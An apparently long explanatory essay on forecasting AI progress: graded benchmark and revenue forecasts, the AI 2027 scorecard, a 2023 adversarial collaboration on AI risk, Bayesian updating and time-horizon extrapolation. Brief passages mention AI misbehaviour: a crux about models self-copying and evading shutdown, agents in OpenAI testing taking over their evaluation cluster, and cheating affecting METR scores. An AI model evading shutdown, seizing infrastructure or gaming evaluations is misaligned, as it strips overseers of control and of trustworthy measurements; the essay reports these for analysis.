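| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
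| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and two were too low. On average across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasts, but the ranges for revenue contained it much less often.

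These respondents were unusually bullish on AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They still underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half, and they overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so a year of good forecasts did not show which group was right about the following decade.

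### How "AI 2027" has fared

*AI 2027* made many checkable predictions, and its authors grade them by pace. A pace of 100% means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means they are taking twice as long. The scenario put a leading company's valuation at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the scenario's pace.

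*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. The authors had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Their revenue forecast was closer, at $18 billion compared with OpenAI's annualised figure of about $20 billion. They had also imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate that the lead among the top American companies is at most two months.

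The grade depends on the averaging method and the version of the forecast used. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises it to 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power, and the authors did not want one subject to dominate. Measured by METR's 80% time horizon, AI has progressed at 104% of the pace predicted by one version of their model and 66% of the pace in the graph they first published, which contained an error.

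Their mistake about how much AI speeds up AI research had a different cause. They mainly overestimated the speedup in early 2025, rather than how fast it would grow. They made that estimate before METR published an experiment in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. They later lowered it, and put the speedup at the end of 2025 at about the level they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

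The authors graded the scenario again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives a pace of 70% to 90%, and they used about 75% in their calculations. They had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% does not by itself mean that AI progress sped up. They considered the scenario's early-2026 passage on automated coding accurate, but counted its mid-2026 passage, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, as more of a miss. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, which the AI Digest respondents had also misjudged.

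A pace of 65% or 75% is respectable for such a detailed scenario, particularly since it predicted faster progress than some of its authors' own median forecasts. But most of the predictions graded so far concern steady improvement, and the predictions of a sharp acceleration in 2027 can't be checked yet. The AI Futures Project itself doubted that evidence from 2026 would show whether that acceleration will begin on schedule.

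Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also predicted AGI by 2027 in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an independent assessment, rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as still open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade.

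### Why the speed is harder to predict than the direction

The direction of change in AI is easier to forecast than its timing, because it often requires only the observation that more money, computing power and research effort are going into the field. Forecasting a date also requires the growth rate, and small errors in that rate compound. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that has made predictions since 2018, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, most with a deadline of about a year. It finds that its misses have more to do with timing than direction. For example, the 2018 report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The prediction was marked wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

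Human decisions are another source of error. The same authors scored 63% on research forecasts, counting partial hits as half, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The two weaker categories had four forecasts each, so the exact percentages mean little. The ordering is still plausible, because a merger can collapse when one board changes its mind, while any of the many laboratories working on a benchmark can raise the top score.

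Benchmark scores are also easier to forecast than AI use because each benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a published history. Revenue depends on prices, on how much computing power a company can offer its customers, and on how quickly firms change their habits. The AI Digest respondents started from outdated revenue figures, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion and the threefold growth that the more optimistic among them assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold.

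Cotra's forecasts for 2026 suggest a similar divide among tasks. In January she listed easier tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. In August she reviewed the others in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

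The largest gains were in mathematics, where several systems had scored full marks at that summer's Olympiad. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, one of the harder tasks, and Cotra could not tell whether an AI agent could yet organise a child's birthday party. She warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so her results may overstate the pace of progress on ordinary work.

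People who set aside a trend because a task looks hard tend to miss sudden gains. AI Digest respondents' forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low, and many had argued from the difficulty of the problems instead of extending past scores. Some also assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish strong hacking results. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Those rates cover several decades, so the early years of the AI boom cannot settle which range is right, but the superforecasters' range left little room for a boom this large.

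Forecasters can also err by treating a sudden gain as the new trend. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% within weeks of the test's release. Forecasts made before o3 were typically about 30 points below the final result, and forecasts made after it were about 10 points too high. Epoch's reviewer had himself expected a score clearly above 50%, and later concluded that he had read too much into o3. Extending a trend works best when it includes enough past results to show that a single jump is unusual.

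### Forecasts beyond five years

Almost all of this evidence concerns forecasts of three years or less. Research on longer-range forecasts is mostly about politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of predictions that 284 experts had made since the 1980s. On average, the experts did no better than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy had declined towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

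A forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015 gave more encouraging results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the tournament showed organisers can find people and methods that substantially beat simple baselines. But superforecasters are identified by their accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years, so their record does not show that they can forecast decades ahead.

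In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a rare test of longer-range forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change, so long-range forecasting skill is possible on some questions. The result may not carry over to AI, because nuclear proliferation and borders change slowly, while the best scores on some AI tests have gone from near zero to near perfect within a few years.

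Cotra's 2020 model of when companies would be able to train transformative AI is one of the few AI forecasts old enough to check over about five years. According to Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between multiplying efficiency by about 4 and multiplying it by 243.

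She had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. She had also said this was the input she was least sure of. Her other two inputs were accurate, but the forecast was still wrong because her estimate of algorithmic progress was off by a factor of more than 60 within five years.

The 2022 tournament will eventually provide a broader test. One question that resolves in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI plans to compare the same people's accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050.

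## Why people who expect the same next few years disagree about what follows

People's records on short-range forecasts have not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, so researchers have asked people who disagree which earlier events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2023 with forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI. In 2025 a workshop looked for near-term disputes between the two sides of the *AI 2027* debate, and in November 2026 Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their differences on Patel's podcast. The participants in all three agreed on a good deal, but this did little to settle their disagreement about what happens later.

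### Two months of argument in 2023

The 2023 project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change each of their minds. The project recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or yearly world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

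The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued in an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They and the organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer study.

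The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because of how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle, because when the organisers asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers largely matched what the other side had written. Opponents in other fields also tend to keep their views. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Calvin Isch, Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock surveyed 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

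### What the best crux would settle

The question expected to narrow the gap between the groups most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer would narrow the gap between every possible pair of opponents. The median pair's gap was expected to shrink by about 5%.

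That pair was Blake (a pseudonym), a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. The table shows what each would believe after learning the answer.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 |
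| Chance that they find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |

If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would become more worried, Blake's view would hardly change, and their disagreement would grow. It would shrink only if evaluators did not find the abilities, which both thought more likely. Taking both outcomes into account, Rosenberg and colleagues expected a gap of 21.48 points, 1.22 points less than at the start. This differs from the plain weighted average of the two gaps, about 21.7, probably because the researchers scored disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

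The groups disagreed about some events. The median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. The concerned group put the chance that the American government would require tests of AI systems before release at 80%, and the sceptics put it at 10%. But agreeing about these events would not have made them agree about the risk. A testing law would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk in either group.

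Another question shows more clearly that the two groups could agree on a forecast but disagree about what it implied. Both gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, experts chosen by the concerned side would accept a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

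For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would raise the chance of extinction from AI to at least 5%, and for concerned participants, whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers would ignore such a change. Each side may reasonably assume that colleagues it trusts would change their views only for a good reason, but such questions are poor tests for anyone who trusts different people.

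### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were closer when the organisers asked about longer periods and a wider range of harm. The new question covered AI causing extinction, the loss of half the world's population or a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
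| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up. The abstract of the project's 2025 journal article, on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, likewise gives 30% to 40% for both groups on questions that extend to 2500 and beyond.

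This agreement came from counting a wider range of harm and extending the forecast period from this century to a thousand years. For this century, the wider range reduced the ratio between the groups' forecasts from more than 150 to about five, but increased the gap from about 20 percentage points to 27. The longer period then reduced the gap to 10 points. Nobody can check a thousand-year forecast, and some participants may have picked a moderate number because they had no idea. This is not enough to conclude that the two groups agree about AI and differ only about dates.

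Still, timing is part of the dispute. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics argued that the remaining tasks could matter a great deal, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They gave that last outcome about a 20% chance by 2100, while the concerned gave it 4%.

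### A workshop that looked for a near-term dispute

In July 2025, Larsen of *AI 2027* and Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This led to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, wrote the first draft, and both sides revised it until it represented their views.

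The next table compares their main shared predictions with what had happened by November 2026.

| Shared prediction from 2025 | When it applies | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Within a few years | On course. The best score on RE-Bench passed the human-expert level in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
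| Automating parts of AI research will speed up the whole, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | Disputed. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed |
| AI will mostly be a tool that cannot work alone for long | Until strong AGI | Unclear, because "long" has no definition. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its own four- to eight-hour research tasks |
| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Not yet due |
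| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Not yet due |
| AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss | No date | Partly supported. Agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | No date | Too early to tell |

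The benchmark prediction has held up so far. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They were more cautious about exact dates, saying only that AI could "possibly" do so by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in three companies' recent technical reports, which no result could disprove. The prediction about errands is also hard to disprove, because both sides said that continued failures would not surprise them very much. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the wording, since two people who give an event a 30% and an 80% chance can both call it possible.

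The prediction about research speed was riskier, and it is already hard to judge. Both sides expected that whenever AI took over one part of the research, another part would become the bottleneck. Cotra has since called the acceleration at AI companies dramatic, based on an estimate that research speed has doubled. Neither side said in 2025 how large a speedup would count as dramatic, so both can claim that the evidence fits.

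Even in 2025, the two sides disagreed about what their shared forecasts implied. Both accepted that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but they disagreed about how much, so they drew different conclusions from the same scores. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected developers to fix AI's failures on simple errands within about ten years, and plausibly within five. They also treated tests of AI research skills, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence about how soon AI would automate that research.

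### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

Kokotajlo no longer supports one of the shared predictions he signed. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, and agreed, "though only barely", that it would probably not arrive before 2029. By November 2026, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029.

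In the conversation that Patel published, Erdil says he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about the "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research enormously even though the supply of computing power and outside data stays roughly fixed. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10% to 20% over three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow.

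The two men agree about much of what should follow from these numbers, and both think the situation is serious enough at either probability to need a proper plan. Even if they agreed on the probability, they would still disagree about how future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly behave well.

Patel opened by describing Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned systems unless AI companies slow down substantially. Listeners who accepted Patel's description would have overestimated how much the guests disagreed.

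Erdil's predictions for 2027 include robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store. These predictions are bold, but if they came true, they would do little to favour his view over Kokotajlo's, because someone who expects superhuman AI soon would also expect AI to be good at games. Whether AI research is fully automated in 2027 would be a much better test.

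### How evidence changes a probability

Bayes' rule explains why a correct forecast can leave a disagreement almost untouched. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probability of the claim is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

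Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the view that AI will transform the world within a few years, and 90% to the view that change will be gradual. The prior odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Then an AI system reaches a high score on a new benchmark. People who hold the fast view had given this a 95% chance, and those who hold the gradual view had given it 90%. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of about 0.117, or a probability of about 10.5%.

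The benchmark result was impressive, but it was almost as likely under the gradual view as under the fast view. It would take about 41 such results, each independent of the others, to raise the probability of the fast view from 10% to 50%. Benchmark scores tend to rise together because the same improved models produce them, so even 41 would not be enough.

A failure would have been more informative. Failure had a 5% chance under the fast view and a 10% chance under the gradual view, so it would have halved the odds of the fast view and lowered its probability to about 5.3%. Similarly, the 2023 crux would bring Yael and Blake closer together only if evaluators did not find the dangerous abilities.

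Suppose an event occurs that is ten times as probable on the fast view as on the gradual one. For a person who gave the fast view a 10% probability, the odds rise from 0.111 to 1.11, and the probability rises to about 53%. A person who began at 50% would reach 91%. The two would still disagree, but both would now think the fast view more likely than not.

Applying the rule to the actual forecasts shows that some disputes are much larger than others. If "over 50%" means 55%, Erdil would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 to move from 20% to Kokotajlo's figure, or about 11 to move from 10%. A sceptic in the 2023 study would have needed a ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%. The forecasts concern different questions, but the ratios suggest that a single surprising year could bring Kokotajlo and Erdil into agreement, while the 2023 groups would need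 several surprises.

Full automation of AI research could be such a surprise. Suppose the chance of it happening in 2027 is 55% on Kokotajlo's view and 10% on a rival view. Someone who started out finding the two views equally plausible would give Kokotajlo's an 85% chance of being the right one if it happened that year, and 33% if it did not. The 10% is an illustration, but any low probability would give a similar result.

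Bayes' rule also limits how much people can expect to change their minds, because their present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. The sceptics' low starting point, rather than stubbornness, therefore explains part of the disappointing 5% figure. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, after the METR finding, but considered that finding very unlikely.

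### When people read the same evidence differently

The 2023 participants often disagreed about the likelihood ratio, which the worked example assumes is the same for everyone. For example, ten participants said that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some took rapid growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

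People also imagine the details of an event differently. If they hear only that an AI system resisted shutdown, a worried person may imagine it fighting off a government, while a sceptic may imagine a program that only technically met the definition. They then draw different conclusions. More exact questions can reduce this problem, but it may be hard to know in advance which details matter.

The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who share the same priors must reach the same probability once their probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge among them. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the assumption of identical priors is problematic, and honest estimates can be difficult to make common knowledge. Both conditions were doubtful in 2023, when the groups started from very different probabilities and many participants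 distrusted the other side's judgement.

### Past cases that set the starting point

People often base a prior on a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar. For AI, the choice of class can determine much of the forecast before anyone looks at new data.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, the internet and the industrial revolution, which changed society a great deal but took firms and workers time to adapt to. In Asterisk, they write that they expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks eventually, much as machines took over most physical work, but that people will still have plenty to do. Their opponents answer that strong AGI could, by definition, learn the next job as soon as it had finished the last one, which no earlier machine could do.

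Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this answer. They agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within a decade. The comparison with electricity is therefore a good guide to present AI systems, but it can't establish how soon someone will build a very different kind. They need a separate argument for that, namely that such a system would have to learn from long experience in the outside world. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement in AI would make this more likely.

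Anyone who had extended the growth rates of earlier centuries in 1750 would have missed the industrial revolution, the largest economic change on record. A defender of gradual change can reply that the revolution itself took several generations. Participants in the 2023 study drew different lessons from economic history. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance to economic growth of more than 15% in a year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave it 2%. Even the highest sceptic's estimate, 11.2%, was below the lowest concerned participant's, 15%.

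Failed predictions about AI form another reference class. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a history into a rough probability. If an event has not happened in n years, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next k years at k/(n + k + 1). Seventy years have passed without AGI since the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, so the rule gives AGI about a 4% chance of arriving in the next three years.

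Starting the count in 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition, is just as reasonable. With only 14 years of failure, the chance in the next three years rises to about 17%. Neither number deserves much trust, because the rule uses no information about how AI works or how much companies spend on it. But changing the starting year alone quadruples the prior. Forecasters have also underestimated progress, as most did in the 2022 tournament. So although past failures are a good reason to doubt confident dates, they do little to support confidence that nothing will happen.

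Many concerned participants reasoned from human evolution. When humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. These participants argued that less intelligent species do badly when a more intelligent one arrives, and that people could soon be the less intelligent species. Blake objected that nobody has ever tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct since humans appeared.

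The cockroach example counters the claim that superior intelligence leads to deliberate extermination. It works less well against the fear that AI would destroy people as a side effect of pursuing something else, which is how humans have eliminated many species. A better objection is that people build AI systems and train them on human writing, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans. Evolution has no similar case, so the comparison is a reason to take the danger seriously but doesn't help much in choosing between a 1% and a 20% risk.

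### Who has to prove what

People who start out thinking disaster is unlikely place the burden of proof on anyone who expects one, while those who start out thinking it likely place it on anyone who expects things to go well. In the 2023 study, many sceptics thought theoretical arguments should carry little weight without real examples. Blake compared some of the concerned group's reasoning to the fears that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Erdil takes a milder version of this position, saying the evidence for a software-only singularity does not justify high confidence.

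Sceptics also argued that extinction requires many steps. AI would have to become powerful enough, develop harmful aims, escape control and then succeed in killing everyone. If there are five such steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. This result depends almost entirely on the 50%. At 90% a step, it is about 59%. Counting steps can therefore make a story seem less likely without showing that any step is improbable.

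Yael reversed the argument, saying that survival also requires many things to go right. If ten AI developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster, and their successes are independent, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60%. This version has the same weakness, because developers share methods and learn from each other's accidents, so their chances are not independent, and one developer's failure need not be fatal.

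A stronger reason to demand real examples is that long chains of abstract reasoning about technology have often been wrong, and an observed failure can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed in the theory. But waiting for such examples works only if smaller failures come before a large one and people have time to respond. Many sceptics expected both. Some concerned participants expected little time between the first clear warning and a loss of control, so in their view anyone who waits for proof is already assuming that the danger will develop slowly.

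Another concerned participant suggested the more modest rule that nobody should start with extreme confidence, since different reference classes lead to different priors. This counts most against forecasts like that of the sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of one million would raise that forecast to only about 0.1%. But the rule doesn't determine where between 1% and 50% to start.

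### Selection and incentives

The size of the 2023 gap is partly due to how the organisers chose participants. They recruited sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and concerned participants who they expected would put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned group. In the larger 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The 2023 study was designed to explain a strong disagreement, so its medians are weak evidence of what most experts think.

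Selection also affects who is in each group before any study begins. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to work in AI safety, which could make the field look more worried than a neutral group with the same knowledge. The best reply is that the same thing would happen if the danger were real, since people who recognised it would want to work on it. Superforecasters are selected for accuracy on past questions, which lasted 214 days on average in one large competition. A habit of expecting little change may work well over that period but badly over 77 years.

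Tetlock and his colleagues have suggested that motives matter too. In their 2025 paper on the 2022 tournament, they propose that forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them soon. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk.

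The pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the trend will break later. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it automates research would make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the next fifty. The pattern therefore does little to favour either explanation over the other. The mistaken guesses about other people's forecasts are better evidence of bias, although they could also come from spending time with colleagues who share one's worries. Sceptics' forecasts for 2100 can't be tested any sooner, so the same temptation applies to them.

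Kokotajlo works for a nonprofit known for its warnings, and Erdil works for a company that develops AI, so either could have a motive for his views. Kokotajlo has at least moved his forecasts in both directions. Within months of publishing *AI 2027*, he pushed his median for strong AGI back from 2028 to 2030, which made the scenario in his best-known work look less likely. In 2026 he returned to earlier dates.

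## How a trend is turned into a date

Many published dates for advanced AI start from a short calculation. The forecaster takes a quantity that has been growing, picks a threshold that would matter, and works out when the quantity will reach it if growth continues. Forecasters using the same data can get dates years apart because they choose different starting levels, growth rates or thresholds, or assume differently shaped curves.

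### The calculation

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the present level. If the threshold is eight times the present level, three doublings remain, and at four months per doubling, that takes a year.

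Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tests. A work-month of 167 hours is about 13.9 times that horizon, or 3.8 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is about 167 times that horizon, or 7.4 doublings away. The table shows when the horizon would reach each threshold at three rates.

| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
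|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

These dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. The shortest doubling time is METR's estimate since 2024, and the longest is close to its estimate since 2019. The choice of doubling time shifts the work-month date by 15 months and the work-year date by 29, because an error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling.

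An error in the estimate of AI's present level moves every forecast date by the same amount. If AI is already twice as capable as the forecaster thinks, it will reach every threshold one doubling time sooner. Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the trend reaches a work-year in December 2028 if it starts from the low end and in September 2027 if it starts from the high end.

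Scoring decisions can matter even more. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. If the horizon doubles every four months, that difference moves every projected date by at least 18 months.

Some forecasters start from a line fitted through many models instead of from the newest one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) does this to study whether companies might soon write their own software instead of buying it. It finds a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, and its line reaches a work-month in about September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours with the same doubling time gives June 2027. This date is earlier mainly because Opus 4.6 is above the line, which passes through roughly 7 hours in February 2026.

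### Which past rate to extend

In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) calculated doubling times for three periods, using both its original tasks and its expanded set. Brackets show confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Expanded 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
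| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two estimates of growth since 2019 almost match, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and used their old results in both. For later periods, the expanded set gave faster growth because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

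Other methods give rates within the same range. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a statistical model from educational testing and got a doubling time of 4.3 months. *BRIDGE* (2026) used AI models' performance on tasks to estimate how long those tasks take people, and found a doubling time of about six months.

Choosing which years of data to use is partly a judgement about what caused the progress. Someone who uses only data since 2024 assumes that whatever sped up progress then will last, while someone who goes back to 2019 averages over years when companies built and trained models quite differently. Malo and colleagues tested the older trend by fitting a line only to leading models released before February 2025, when coding agents arrived. All eight leading models released later did better than the line predicted,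 and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. This is good evidence that the older rate was too slow for 2025 and early 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, because the same few improvements in training may explain all eight results.

Even the recent rate may be out of date. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would shorten to between 1.3 and 3.1 months, and the 7.4 doublings to a work-year would take between 10 and 23 months instead of about 30. But nobody has shown that time horizons speed up by the same factor as Anthropic's index, which combines different tests.

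### Why a work-year horizon would not automate a job

A model with a horizon of one work-year would still fail half of the test tasks of that length. Using a faster and a slower trend, Malo and colleagues calculated that models would reach 80% success on work-month tasks between September 2028 and August 2030, and on work-year tasks between January 2030 and August 2032. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Commenters who work on METR's analysis disputed this, and one had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Because the 80% horizons themselves are disputed, the dates based on them are less certain than the 50% dates, whatever growth rate is assumed.

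Jobs also include work that tests of separate tasks leave out. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an open-source project that used AI agents to write 12 applications aimed at products such as Photoshop and Excel. In 12 days of public development, the suite grew to more than 2.6 million lines of code. By the project's own account, the median application was only 50% ready for real work. Someone still had to find the missing features, check reliability and maintain the programs.

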